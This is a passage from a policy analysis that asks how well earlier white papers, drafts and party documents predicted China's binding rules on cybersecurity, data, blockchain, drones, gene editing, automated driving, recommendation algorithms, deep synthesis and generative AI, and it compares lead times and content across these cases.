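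The statute adopted much of this material. It requires real names for phone service, internet access, posting and messaging, and it repeats the 2012 decision's principle that companies may collect personal data only when necessary and with consent. It also gave a firmer legal basis to a 1994 scheme that grades networks by importance and sets security duties for each grade. A lawyer who knew the existing rules in 2014 could have drafted a good part of the law without reading think-tank papers.

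Other parts were harder to foresee. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must store personal and other important data in China, and their purchases may face a security review. The nearest precedent for the storage requirement came from outside internet regulation. In a 2011 notice, the central bank told banks to keep customers' personal financial data in the country.

Ministry rules gave little help with timing, because they had been accumulating for more than a decade. Party documents were more useful. In October 2014 the Central Committee issued a decision on the rule of law that called for more internet legislation, including on network security. The Cybersecurity Law followed just over two years later. The lead time between the 2020 party outline and the deep synthesis rule was almost the same, but two cases are too few for a rule of thumb.

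### Telecoms, where the rules piled up and no law came

In 2023, Sheehan forecast a national AI law, using the Cybersecurity Law as his model. Telecoms regulation had accumulated in much the same way. According to CAICT, the State Council issued telecoms regulations in 2000, and the industry ministry added rules on licences, equipment, service quality and users' data. Thirteen provincial legislatures and ten provincial governments had passed their own rules on building and protecting telecoms facilities. CAICT counted about 166 countries with a telecoms law and argued that China needed one too, because new services had outgrown its low-ranking rules.

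The telecoms law was one of four laws that CAICT discussed in its outlook in December 2018:

| Law | What CAICT urged | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography Law | Speed up its release | Passed October 2019 | 10 months |
| Telecommunications Law | Move it to deliberation | Not passed by the end of the term in March 2023 | Miss |
| Data Security Law | Research and draft it | Passed June 2021 | 30 months |
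| Personal Information Protection Law | Start work as soon as possible | Passed August 2021 | 32 months |

CAICT's white paper was right about three of four laws, but all four were already in the legislature's five-year plan, published three months earlier. CAICT pointed this out itself. The white paper therefore added no information about which laws to expect. Its wording was also misleading about their order, since it presented the telecoms law as ready for deliberation and the two data laws as barely begun.

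The public record doesn't show who or what held up the telecoms law. A likely reason is that the law wasn't urgent, because the industry ministry could already run the sector under the 2000 regulations and amend its own rules. CAICT had an interest in the law because it belongs to the industry ministry, which would have administered it.

CAICT also made its own proposals for what the laws should contain, and only some matched the final laws. For data security, it proposed that the state classify data by importance and require risk assessments, and the law does both. For personal data, it proposed different standards for different industries, from strict ones for online medicine to a few prohibitions for construction and electricity. It also proposed a specialised agency to end overlapping supervision. The legislature adopted neither proposal. The personal data law bases extra protections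 on the kind of data, such as health or biometric data, and leaves enforcement with several departments coordinated by the CAC.

### Personal data: sixteen years from draft to law

The first attempt at a personal data law had better backing than most expert drafts. In 2003 the State Council's informatization office, which promoted information technology, commissioned the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to study the subject. A team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua examined privacy laws in the European Union, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, according to DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance*. The team finished a draft in 2005 and published three volumes of research in 2006.

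NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on a site that tracks the legislature, lists the law in the legislative plan for 2008 to 2013, in the second category, for bills that still need work. The page does not list it in the next five-year plan. The law returned in 2018 in the first category, for bills considered ready, and the Standing Committee passed it on 20 August 2021, ten months after first receiving an official draft.

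Zhou explained the delay in an interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). In 2008 a government reorganisation moved the informatization work to a bureau inside a ministry, which had less power to push the law forward. There was also less public pressure, because cloud computing and big data were new and had not yet caused many visible harms. Public pressure grew after cases such as that of Xu Yuyu, a student from a poor family who died after fraudsters used her personal data to steal her tuition money. Zhou took part in both attempts and was explaining them afterwards, so his account may be incomplete, but it fits the plans, in which the project lost its place after it lost its sponsor and regained it after the scandals.

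Meanwhile, the state made misuse of personal data a crime in 2009, and by 2013 it had added the Standing Committee's decision on online information, a regulation on credit reporting and new clauses in the consumer law. A 2005 forecast that China would pass some binding rule on personal data within five years would therefore have been correct, unlike a forecast of a comprehensive law.

The scholars could hardly have foreseen everything in the 2021 law, which has provisions on automated decisions and special duties for large platforms. Zhou said the biggest difference between the two attempts was the growth of the technology industry, whose largest companies had come to run services that people treated as infrastructure.

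A recommended standard on personal information security, which TC260 published much later, in December 2017, came closer. It set requirements for collecting, storing, using and sharing personal data, gave sensitive data stronger protection and asked companies to assess the impact of risky uses. The law that the legislature passed 44 months later has counterparts to all of these provisions. The two texts match partly because both sets of drafters knew the European Union's data protection rules well.

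### Blockchain: the right topic from the wrong ministry

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, so that no single computer can easily change an old entry. In July 2016 a department of the industry ministry commissioned a standards institute and several companies, including Ant Financial, WeBank and Ping An, to study the technology. The resulting white paper, *中国区块链技术和应用发展白皮书* (2016), appeared on 18 October.

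The companies and the institute mainly asked for supportive policies, easier market access with supervision after entry, investment funds, pilot projects and university courses. They also named 21 priorities for new standards, including one on identifying customers, and warned that criminals could exploit the lack of norms. They did not recommend a registration system or controls on what people might write on a blockchain.

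On 19 October 2018 the CAC published a draft rule on blockchain services that did both, and it issued the final text 83 days later, on 10 January 2019. Under DigiChina's *Blockchain Information Service Management Regulations*, a translation of the rule, providers must:

- file their details with the CAC within ten working days of starting a service
- check users' real identities
- act quickly against banned content
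- keep logs for at least six months
- report new products and functions to the CAC for a security assessment

Fines go up to 30,000 yuan, a small sum for a large company. The registry opened on 28 January 2019, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China issues new regulation on blockchain*. Just over 1,000 providers had filed by the end of October 2020.

Papers from the industry ministry's side contained little sign of this even in the last weeks before the draft. CAICT released a white paper on 5 September 2018 as part of its work to bring blockchain into the wider economy (Pandaily, *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology Releases Blockchain White Paper*). DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), published three days before the CAC's draft, excerpts a second CAICT paper, on blockchain security. The excerpts describe national policy as focused on development, with security guidance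 only beginning to take shape, and the dangers they discuss are software flaws, pyramid schemes and worthless coins.

Whatever blockchain's value to industry, the CAC, as a content regulator, worried about records that nobody could delete. In April 2018, someone stored an open letter by a Peking University student on the Ethereum blockchain after censors had removed it from Chinese websites.

The CAC's earlier rules were the best guide to its later ones. Between June 2016 and February 2018, it issued rules for eight kinds of online service, from search engines to microblogs, as well as a central rule on online news. CAICT called this the "1+8" system. Someone who knew these rules could have guessed that the next popular service would get a similar one, covering real names and responsibility for content. The 2016 white paper was more useful for predicting what the standards bodies would do.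 It listed a reference architecture for blockchain among its priorities, and China published a national standard on one in May 2023.

### Facial recognition: a certain topic and a slow rule

A ministry rule can take years even when a law requires it, as happened with facial recognition. The 2021 personal data law required the CAC to write special rules for the technology, so after that the topic could be predicted without a white paper. The CAC published a draft in August 2023 and issued the final rule with the police ministry in March 2025. That was 19 months after the draft, about twice the gap for the slowest of the four AI rules.

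One of the main duties in the 2025 rule had appeared in earlier texts. In April 2021 TC260 published a draft standard that asked organisations to offer people an alternative to facial recognition for proving their identity. Three months later the Supreme People's Court told lower courts that property managers may not make a face scan the only way into a housing compound. The 2025 rule more generally prohibits making facial recognition the only method of verification where another would serve the same purpose.

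The 2023 draft would have required anyone storing the faces of more than 10,000 people to file with the CAC. The final rule kept this requirement but raised the threshold to 100,000 and exempted research and the training of algorithms. Both changes make the rule lighter for companies, which suggests that concern about burdening the industry was one cause of the delay, although the CAC did not explain the delay.

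### Drones and gene editing: official drafts that waited for years

Drafts of State Council regulations have been much less reliable guides to timing than the CAC's drafts of AI rules.

In January 2018 the office of the national air traffic control commission published a draft regulation on drones. It sorted drones into five classes by size and performance and kept light drones below 120 metres unless they had permission to fly higher. Both ideas are in the final regulation, but Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, as head of the Central Military Commission, did not sign it until 31 May 2023, more than five years later.

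The signatures help explain the delay. The military controls most of China's airspace, so the regulation needed the agreement of both the armed forces and the civilian government. The leadership also replaced the commission whose office had written the draft, much as the 2008 reorganisation had removed the sponsor of the personal data law. No public document shows which of these caused the delay. Meanwhile, the civil aviation authority dealt with the most urgent problem on its own by requiring owners to register drones of 250 grams or more from June 2017.

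Rules on human gene editing took longer, even after a scandal. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The health commission published a draft regulation on new biomedical technologies within about three months. The State Council issued the final version in autumn 2025, more than six and a half years after the draft.

The scandal did speed up a narrower response. In December 2020 the legislature amended the criminal law to punish anyone who implants an edited human embryo in serious circumstances. Lawmakers could add one article to a bill already under consideration, while the regulation had to set conditions for whole fields of medicine. The regulation also became less strict after the draft, which would have required official approval before clinical research. The final text lets hospitals file their studies after ethics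 review, but still requires official approval for wider clinical use.

Ethical guidelines from the science and health ministries addressed the central issue in 2003, barring researchers from implanting embryos used in stem cell research. That principle took 17 years to reach the criminal law, and might have taken longer without the scandal.

### Automated driving: rules for tests, but no national law

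Legislation on self-driving cars had early, high-level support. The State Council's 2017 AI plan named automated driving as a field where officials should draft safety rules sooner than in others. In February 2020, eleven ministries and commissions published a strategy on intelligent vehicles that promised a basic system of regulations and standards by 2025 and called for changes to the road traffic law.

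Three ministries had already issued trial rules for road tests of automated vehicles in April 2018, and CAICT counted more than ten cities with local versions by the end of that year. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, reports that in 2021 China published a recommended standard defining levels of driving automation, and new guidelines let companies carry passengers and freight in controlled demonstrations. It adds that Shenzhen then passed the first comprehensive local law on automated vehicles, and that national pilot schemes for market access came later.

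The national law changed much more slowly. In spring 2021 the police ministry published a proposed revision of the road traffic law that dealt with the legality of self-driving cars for the first time. The legislature amended the law that April, but only on other points. A full revision reached the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, when Justice Minister He Rong presented a draft that included a safety system for self-driving cars, as the People's Daily reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Two weeks later, a spokesman for the legislature still listed the revision among that year's projects, according to the state news site 中国网 (2026). By then the deadline in the 2020 strategy had passed without the revised national law in place.

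Wang and colleagues see the slow pace as deliberate. They say the state tests rules locally before making them national, so that it can learn about the technology without holding it back. Local permits also reduced the pressure for a law, because companies could run trials without one. The road traffic law covers all drivers, so clauses on self-driving had to wait for agreement on unrelated subjects such as drunk driving.

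A reader in 2020 would have been right to expect detailed official requirements for self-driving cars but wrong to expect a binding national rule by 2025. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a law is delayed by design or by deadlock, because the public record looks much the same either way.

### Topic, content and timing

| Sector | Early nonbinding text | Binding result | Lead time | What the text got wrong |
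|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Party decision, October 2014 | Cybersecurity Law, November 2016 | 24 months | Little, but it gave no detail |
| Telecoms | CAICT white paper, December 2018 | None by March 2023 | Miss | Timing |
| Personal data | Expert draft, 2005 | Law, August 2021 | About 16 years | Timing and the role of large platforms |
| Blockchain | White paper, October 2016 | CAC rule, January 2019 | 27 months | Aim, duties and regulator |
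| Drones | Draft regulation, January 2018 | Regulation, May 2023 | 64 months | Timing |
| Facial recognition | Draft standard, April 2021 | CAC and police rule, March 2025 | 47 months | Little on the main duty, but no filing threshold |
| Gene editing | Draft regulation, February 2019 | Regulation, autumn 2025 | 79 months | Timing and strictness |
| Automated driving | Ministries' strategy, February 2020 | Bill before the legislature, August 2026 | More than 78 months | Timing |

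The documents seem to have been best at predicting which topics the state would regulate. However, most of these sectors are well known because a rule eventually came, so the sample overstates the documents' accuracy. Legislative plans and party decisions also named several of the topics, so little of the predictive success can be attributed to the institute papers.

Early documents better predicted the content of later rules when they came from people close to the final drafters. TC260's standards anticipated duties in the personal data law and the facial recognition rule, and existing CAC rules anticipated most of the blockchain rule. Industry papers mostly recorded what the industry wanted. When an official draft changed, the general duty tended to survive while thresholds and approval requirements became less strict, so a company that prepared for the strictest draft would often have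 done more than it needed to.

Timing was the hardest to predict, and the legal rank of the expected text is a better guide to it than the strength of its wording. The CAC issued the blockchain rule alone, 83 days after the draft. The facial recognition rule had two issuing agencies and took 19 months. The drone and gene editing drafts had to go through the State Council and took 64 and 79 months, so both would miss a five-year deadline. Scandals shortened the wait mainly when lawmakers could respond with a single clause, as they did on gene editing. A forecaster who sees a draft should therefore first check how many bodies still have to agree to it.

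## Could the 2021 and 2022 rules on algorithms and synthetic media have been foreseen?

The CAC's first two AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, have the best-documented history of any AI rules in China. Sheehan traced both through years of newspaper articles, committee work, company reports and party documents. He worked backward from the finished rules, but we can still use his material to judge what a careful outsider could have concluded from public texts at the end of 2017, in mid-2020 and at the end of 2020.

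### What the two rules require

The first rule covers software that chooses which news, videos, products or jobs a person sees. The CAC and its co-signatories issued it on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers must "actively transmit positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically approved content, and their staff must be able to intervene manually in lists of top searches and hot topics. Users can switch recommendations off, delete the tags a service uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. The rule also limits price discrimination, protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and bans using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details and a security self-assessment in the CAC's algorithm registry.

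The deep synthesis rule followed in November 2022. Providers must review users' prompts and the output, put a digital watermark in all of the output, and add a visible label where the public might be misled. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must remind the user to get that person's consent.

### The end of 2017

By 2016 the most popular news app in China was Toutiao, made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao's software picked stories to suit each reader. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The People's Daily soon replied in an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms than before.

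From 18 to 20 September 2017, the newspaper's website ran three articles criticizing recommendation algorithms, and Toutiao in particular. The writers complained that algorithms had replaced human editors, spread vulgar content, trapped readers in an "information cocoon", and harmed creators by ignoring copyright. The last article called on companies to discipline themselves and on the government to improve its regulations.

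A reader at the end of 2017 could therefore have concluded that the party wanted people to control what algorithms promoted. That became the central duty of the 2021 rule, 51 months after the articles. The form and timing of the state's response were much harder to predict, because officials could discipline companies without a new rule. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the company replaced its social news feed with a channel that promoted the party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. A prediction of punishments without a new rule would have seemed correct for about two years.

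Whether the forecast was right also depends on how the question was worded. Suppose the reader had asked whether a binding rule on recommendation algorithms would appear by the end of 2020. The answer is yes if any rule that includes duties on the subject counts, because the CAC's December 2019 rule on online content covers recommendation algorithms. The answer is no if only a rule devoted to them counts, because that rule came a year after the deadline.

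Nobody could have predicted the deepfake rule from Chinese documents of 2017. The word "deepfake" dates from late that year, when a Reddit user who went by that name swapped actresses' faces into pornographic films. Sheehan traced its first mention in Chinese state media to an August 2018 article about an American military research project to detect fake videos.

He also used a simple method, counting how often state media mentioned a term, which may suit AI rules better than an index of the newspaper's front page. Between 2014 and 2016, state media mentioned recommendation algorithms in about one article every couple of months. From late 2016 the articles became more frequent, and many discussed risks. A reader who counted the term could have seen the change as it happened. But nobody seems to have counted the other products that the People's Daily website attacked and no rule followed,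 so we don't know how often the method gives false alarms.

### The middle of 2020

By mid-2020, the best guide to the coming rules was a pair of binding rules that the CAC had issued in late 2019. Both dealt with the same problems, but more crudely.

In August 2019 Zao, an app that put users' faces into film clips, became the most-downloaded free app in China's Apple store within days and raised public concern about privacy and misinformation. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned using deep learning to spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on false material made with it. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hasty response to Zao.

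In December the CAC issued the general rule on online content, which sorts material into encouraged, discouraged and illegal kinds. The rule required platforms to show encouraged content through their recommendation systems and to intervene by hand in lists of hot topics. It also gave users a "right to make selections", which the CAC did not explain. The 2021 rule turned this right into the power to switch recommendations off and delete tags.

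Someone who had read both texts could have predicted several of the later duties. It was harder to tell whether the CAC would write new rules or enforce the ones it had just issued.

The industry alliance AIIA set up a committee at the CAC's request, and in its first year the committee studied recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content. It also ran workshops with universities, think tanks and large platforms. In 2020 the alliance put a slide deck about this work on its website, so outsiders could follow at least the outline.

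The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, under which companies would protect users' data, respect their right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance was testing and certifying news recommenders against its own criteria. All three promises have counterparts in binding law, and the 2021 rule itself contains those on choice and healthy culture.

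The committee's work on deepfakes was further from the later rule. In January 2020 it asked companies to send it descriptions of software that made or detected fakes. It then drafted ways to test detection tools and built a prototype system for managing fabricated videos. The deep synthesis rule instead puts the main burden on the companies that generate the content, requiring them to watermark and label it. The 2019 audio and video rule was a better guide to that duty than the committee's work.

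The CAC took a more hands-on approach from 2020, but the committee's documents contained no warning of this change. A sceptic in mid-2020 could also have mistaken the pledges and certificates for a substitute for regulation. From 2015 to 2019 the CAC had left much to companies' self-discipline, an approach Chinese officials called "collaborative governance", and the pandemic had slowed work on both topics.

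### Tencent's name for deepfakes

In May 2020 Tencent Research Institute, the in-house policy think tank of the company that owns WeChat, published a report on AI-generated content. Its title declared 2020 the first year of "deep synthesis" as a commercial technology. The institute proposed that term as a neutral alternative to "deepfake", which it called "amateur and unscientific" as a name for all AI-generated content. It described uses in entertainment, education and health care, acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference, and urged governments to tolerate useful applications and not rush into regulation.

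Tencent had an obvious interest in this advice, since its streaming platforms, film studio and many online games could all use the technology. It kept making the case in July, when the institute claimed in an article's headline that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the civil code, although the code's clause refers only to fabrication by information technology. *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020) describes a separate Tencent white paper from that month, in which the company asked regulators to "be prudent".

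The May report predicted the vocabulary of the later draft rule remarkably well. According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. The CAC used the term in the title of its draft rule 20 months later, although the Central Committee had written "deepfakes" in its outline in the meantime. The CAC also defined the term as broadly as Tencent had.

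How the term reached the drafters is unknown. Tencent's government relations staff may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy debates. Sheehan suggests that the report partly backfired, because regulators who had worried mainly about face swaps ended up with a rule on nearly everything AI can generate. The regulators may instead have planned a broad rule from the start, in which case the report changed only its name.

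The report was a poorer guide to how strict the rule would be. A reader who took its advice as a forecast would have expected patient, light regulation, not compulsory watermarks, prompt reviews and security assessments within two and a half years. A company can influence the words officials use without getting the policy it wants, so its papers are better evidence of the terms a rule will use than of the duties it will impose.

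### The end of 2020

The Central Committee published its outline for a law-based society on 7 December 2020. *Guidelines outline progress toward law-based society* (Cao, 2020) reported it in English two days later. In DigiChina's translation, *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020), the committee called for "standards and management rules" for a list of new media businesses and for "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes and other such new technology applications".

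| Text | Date | Time after the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule on recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | About 9 months |
| Final rule on recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | About 13 months |
| Draft rule on deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | About 14 months |
| Final rule on deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | About 24 months |

The outline showed that party leaders wanted further rules on both topics, something that had been in doubt in mid-2020. The Chinese phrase for "management rules" (管理办法) commonly appears in the titles of ministry rules, so a reader could also have guessed that the coming texts would be ministry rules. The CAC was the likely author, since it had led on both topics for three years. Both forecasts came true years before the outline's deadline of 2025.

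The other three topics in the same sentence of the outline provide a small check on this success. They are live streaming, "self-media" (accounts run by individuals or small teams) and question-and-answer communities. The CAC issued a revised rule on public accounts in January 2021 and joined six other bodies in issuing measures on live-stream marketing that April. It had published drafts of both before the outline appeared. Question-and-answer communities seem to have received no rule of their own. Four of the five named topics received a new binding rule within two years, although the live-streaming measures cover only marketing.

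The state also acted on other calls in the outline. The legislature passed the personal data law in 2021, and the State Council issued its regulation on protecting minors online in 2023. A law on social credit, which the Central Committee called for in item 11, was still a draft when the period ended in 2025. This is a good record for a party document, but partly because the outline listed work that ministries had nearly finished.

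The outline contains no duties for either AI topic. The duties have separate origins, many of them outside official and institutional papers:

| Feature of the final rules | Earliest known forerunner | Time before the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over what algorithms promote | People's Daily editorial, December 2016 | 60 months |
| Users' choice over recommendations | CAC content rule, December 2019, and the alliance's pledge | About 24 months |
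| Labels on synthetic media | CAC audio and video rule, November 2019 | 36 months |
| The term "deep synthesis" and its wide scope | Tencent report, May 2020 | 30 months |
| Protection of delivery workers | Magazine article, September 2020 | About 16 months |
| Algorithm registry | Liu Deliang's proposal, 2016 | More than five years |
| Ban on monopolistic use | None in the AI papers | Not in the draft |

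### Delivery workers and competition

Two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, held about 98% of China's food delivery market. Their algorithms assign orders, choose routes, and set delivery times and pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of how the algorithms pushed riders to run red lights and ride against the traffic. The reporters drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists of labour, among them Sun Ping and Zheng Guanghai. The article spread quickly and caused an outcry that state media joined.

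On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, issued guidance telling delivery companies not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting times. The CAC then included a clause about workers in its August draft. Sheehan lists the clause among the later additions in one passage, but his dated account places it in the draft. Advisers who worked on the rule told him the article and the outcry had led to the clause.

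None of the institutional documents that Sheehan traced pointed to the clause on workers. The alliance's committee worked on news and finance, Tencent's report dealt with synthetic media, and the outline's passage on algorithms does not mention workers. Someone who followed the news in late 2020 had a better chance of predicting the clause than someone who read only policy papers. Even they would probably have expected it in a labour rule, since the CAC's main concern is online content. Sheehan attributes the clause to the CAC's monitoring and censorship of online discussion, which lets its officials notice public anger early. To predict rules on other topics, a reader could follow which complaints about AI spread fastest online.

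The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices, by contrast, probably came from the market regulator. China Daily's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* mentions the ban along with the final text's rules on fake news and public opinion. The regulator was by then running a campaign against large internet platforms, and its November 2020 draft guidelines on platform monopolies already discussed algorithms. Outsiders could therefore see the state's interest in the issue, but only in documents on competition. The personal data law, which the legislature passed a week before the CAC's draft, also bans unreasonable price discrimination, much as the algorithm rule does.

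### Where the algorithm registry came from

The earliest public proposal that Sheehan found for an algorithm registry is from 2016. A student had died after a dubious medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's largest search engine. At a forum on the scandal, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed that companies register their algorithms, including Baidu's search algorithm, because outsiders could not tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. In a 2019 interview with the newspaper *Legal Daily*, he called for compulsory public disclosure.

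New York City is another possible source for China's algorithm registry. A 2019 mayoral order requires city agencies to report the algorithms they use in making decisions, and the city publishes a directory listing each one's purpose and the kinds of data it uses. One expert pointed to this directory during the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rule. The public entries in China's registry are similar, with a short description of what each algorithm does, but they cover companies rather than government agencies.

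The record shows that Liu made his proposal and that an expert mentioned New York, but we can only guess whether any CAC official knew of Liu's idea or whether the New York example persuaded anyone.

The CAC's earlier work is a more likely model for the mechanics of the algorithm registry, though this is also an inference. Chinese agencies have long kept registries of things as varied as building projects and books, and the CAC opened one for blockchain services in 2019. The algorithm rule set the same ten-day filing deadline as the blockchain rule. Its threshold for filing, an algorithm with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", repeats language from a November 2018 CAC document on security assessments for internet services. A forecaster who knew both texts could have drafted much of the registry clause. It was less certain that the CAC would apply a registry to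 algorithms, because Chinese agencies usually create one only when a new regulation calls for it.

Liu proposed the right instrument more than five years before the rule, so his proposal would narrowly miss a five-year deadline for predictions to come true. His main aim, letting the public check for tampering, was only partly achieved. When the CAC published the first batch of filings in August 2022, it included brief, nontechnical descriptions but withheld most of what companies had told it, including details of their training data.

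### CAICT's white papers on AI

CAICT published a white paper on AI governance in 2020 and its white paper on trustworthy AI in July 2021, a few weeks before the draft rules on recommendation algorithms came out. By 2020 the CAC had already issued its two 2019 rules and asked the alliance that CAICT leads to study algorithms and synthetic media. Even if CAICT had predicted further rules on both topics, an outsider would have learned little new from the prediction.

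According to an entry in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the 2021 paper's aims were AI that is controllable, reliable, transparent and explainable, protects privacy, has clear lines of responsibility and respects diversity (*White Paper on Trustworthy AI*, 2025). A few of these aims match the rules. The right to an explanation is a form of transparency, and the reminder to get consent before editing a face protects privacy. But aims this general would match some part of almost any AI rule, so the overlap is weak evidence that the rules could have been foreseen.

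The recommendation rule also grew out of two decades of controls on online content, and the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. The CAC's content rules, the 2018 document on security assessments and the People's Daily's attacks on Toutiao were all better guides to its text than general principles for AI, but a reader who searched only for papers about AI would have missed them.

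The paper came from a think tank. The OECD's entry correctly labels it "non-binding" but names the industry ministry as the responsible organisation.

### A forward test: ten planned standards

The standards institutes' published lists of planned work allow a fairer test because they predate the outcomes. In July 2020 five bodies, including the standards authorities and the CAC's party office, issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards, which CSET has translated. A year later the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, published its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, with contributions from companies including Huawei and Microsoft's Chinese branch.

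The white paper names ten standards that the field would concentrate on "in the near future". Those ten form the sample here, and a hit is a national standard on the same subject. At least five had appeared by the end of 2024:

| Subject | Stage in July 2021 | Issued |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources for AI platforms | Under study, with a national plan number | 2022 |
| Compression of convolutional neural networks | Under study, with a national plan number | 2023 |
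| Data labelling for machine learning | Under study, with a national plan number | 2023 |
| Machine learning systems | Under study, with a national plan number | 2024 |
| Running deep learning frameworks on different hardware | To be developed | 2024 |

Five is a minimum, because some of the others may have appeared as industry standards or under new titles. They deal with sharing computing power between tasks, server performance, risk assessment, the maturity of AI services and privacy-preserving machine learning.

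The white paper's appendix gives each project's stage. Only four of the ten already had a number in the national standards plan, and all four became national standards within three years. The deep learning framework standard, *GB/T 45079-2024* (2024), started without a number and was the last of the five to appear. A forecaster could therefore have predicted well by looking up which projects the standards authorities had already approved. The institute's choice of priorities would have helped less, much as CAICT's 2018 outlook on internet law had helped little beyond the legislature's plan.

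These standards are also much easier to predict than a binding rule, because they are only recommended, and engineers and companies can agree on a test for servers without settling a political dispute. None of the ten concerns recommendation algorithms or the labelling of synthetic media. The institute counted 215 AI standards that Chinese bodies had issued or were planning, and its detailed list has only one entry under ethics, the model for assessing risk. The CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms five weeks after the white paper went online.

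## Could the 2023 rule on generative AI have been foreseen?

The CAC and two ministries issued the deep synthesis rule in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI that covered nearly the same products as the deep synthesis rule. The earlier rule already applied to software that writes text, but according to Sheehan, officials thought it insufficient because its labels suited fake videos better than text and it covered only online services.

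No known Chinese document from 2022 indicated that a second rule would come so soon, so the rule was unforeseen before ChatGPT. By early 2023 its topic was easy to guess, but companies needed to know which duties it would contain and how strict they would be.

### What the institutes expected in 2022

CAICT and the research arm of the online retailer JD.com published *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书 (2022 年)*, a white paper on AI-generated content, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. It has a section on large language models and notes that they can write dialogue, advertisements and book manuscripts. However, it rates the commercial products poorly, saying that companies often just fill in templates, so their texts all have the same structure and lack feeling.

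CAICT and JD.com expected the technology to advance fastest in media, online shopping, film and entertainment. Their examples include AI newsreaders, virtual hosts that sell cosmetics overnight, and software that restores old films. They called "digital humans" an important future market and expected AI to help build the metaverse, a shared virtual world. Their chapter on uses does not include a general-purpose chatbot.

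The white paper's list of risks also leaves out models that invent facts when nobody intends to deceive, and it has little on where training data should come from. The 2023 draft rule contained demanding clauses on both. The list does cover biased and opaque algorithms, weak content moderation at small companies, fake material made to deceive, and copyright, on which two Chinese courts had reached opposite conclusions about AI-written articles.

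The white paper's legal proposals were closer to what followed. CAICT and JD.com suggested requiring makers of synthetic content to disclose and label it, and platforms to get better at detecting it. But the CAC's draft of the deep synthesis rule, which the white paper cites, had proposed labels eight months earlier. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, published in April 2022, dealt with governance under the broad headings of trustworthiness and safety.

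The older binding rules were again a better guide than the nonbinding documents. The 2023 draft required a security assessment under a 2018 CAC document, an entry in the algorithm registry, labels under the deep synthesis rule and real-name checks under the Cybersecurity Law. A lawyer who knew those texts could have predicted perhaps half of the draft in December 2022. The new parts dealt with training data, the people who label it, and the accuracy of a model's answers.

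### From the April draft to the July text

The final measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Almost every change from the draft made them less strict:

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for "the public" in mainland China, with "the public" undefined | The same, but explicitly exempts companies, universities and research bodies that do not serve the public |
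| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment and registration | All services, before launch | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
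| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Overuse | Providers must guard against dependence by all users | Providers must guard against dependence by minors |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service, and no fines beyond those in other laws |

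The final text also added articles that encourage innovation, shared computing power and public training data. Some duties did not change in substance. Providers still bear a content producer's responsibility for what their models generate, and must still train data labelers and handle users' complaints.

Analysts disagree about how much the scope changed between the draft and the final rule. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a summary of a workshop at Google, call this the most significant amendment, because they read the draft as covering all uses of generative AI, including research. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, written while the CAC was still considering comments, argued that the Chinese draft covered developers only if they served the public, and that a widely circulated English translation had turned one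 condition into two. If they are right, the final text mostly spelled out an exemption that the draft already implied. The Chinese wording supports them, but a hospital or factory using a model internally could not have been sure it was exempt, because the draft did not say who counted as the public.

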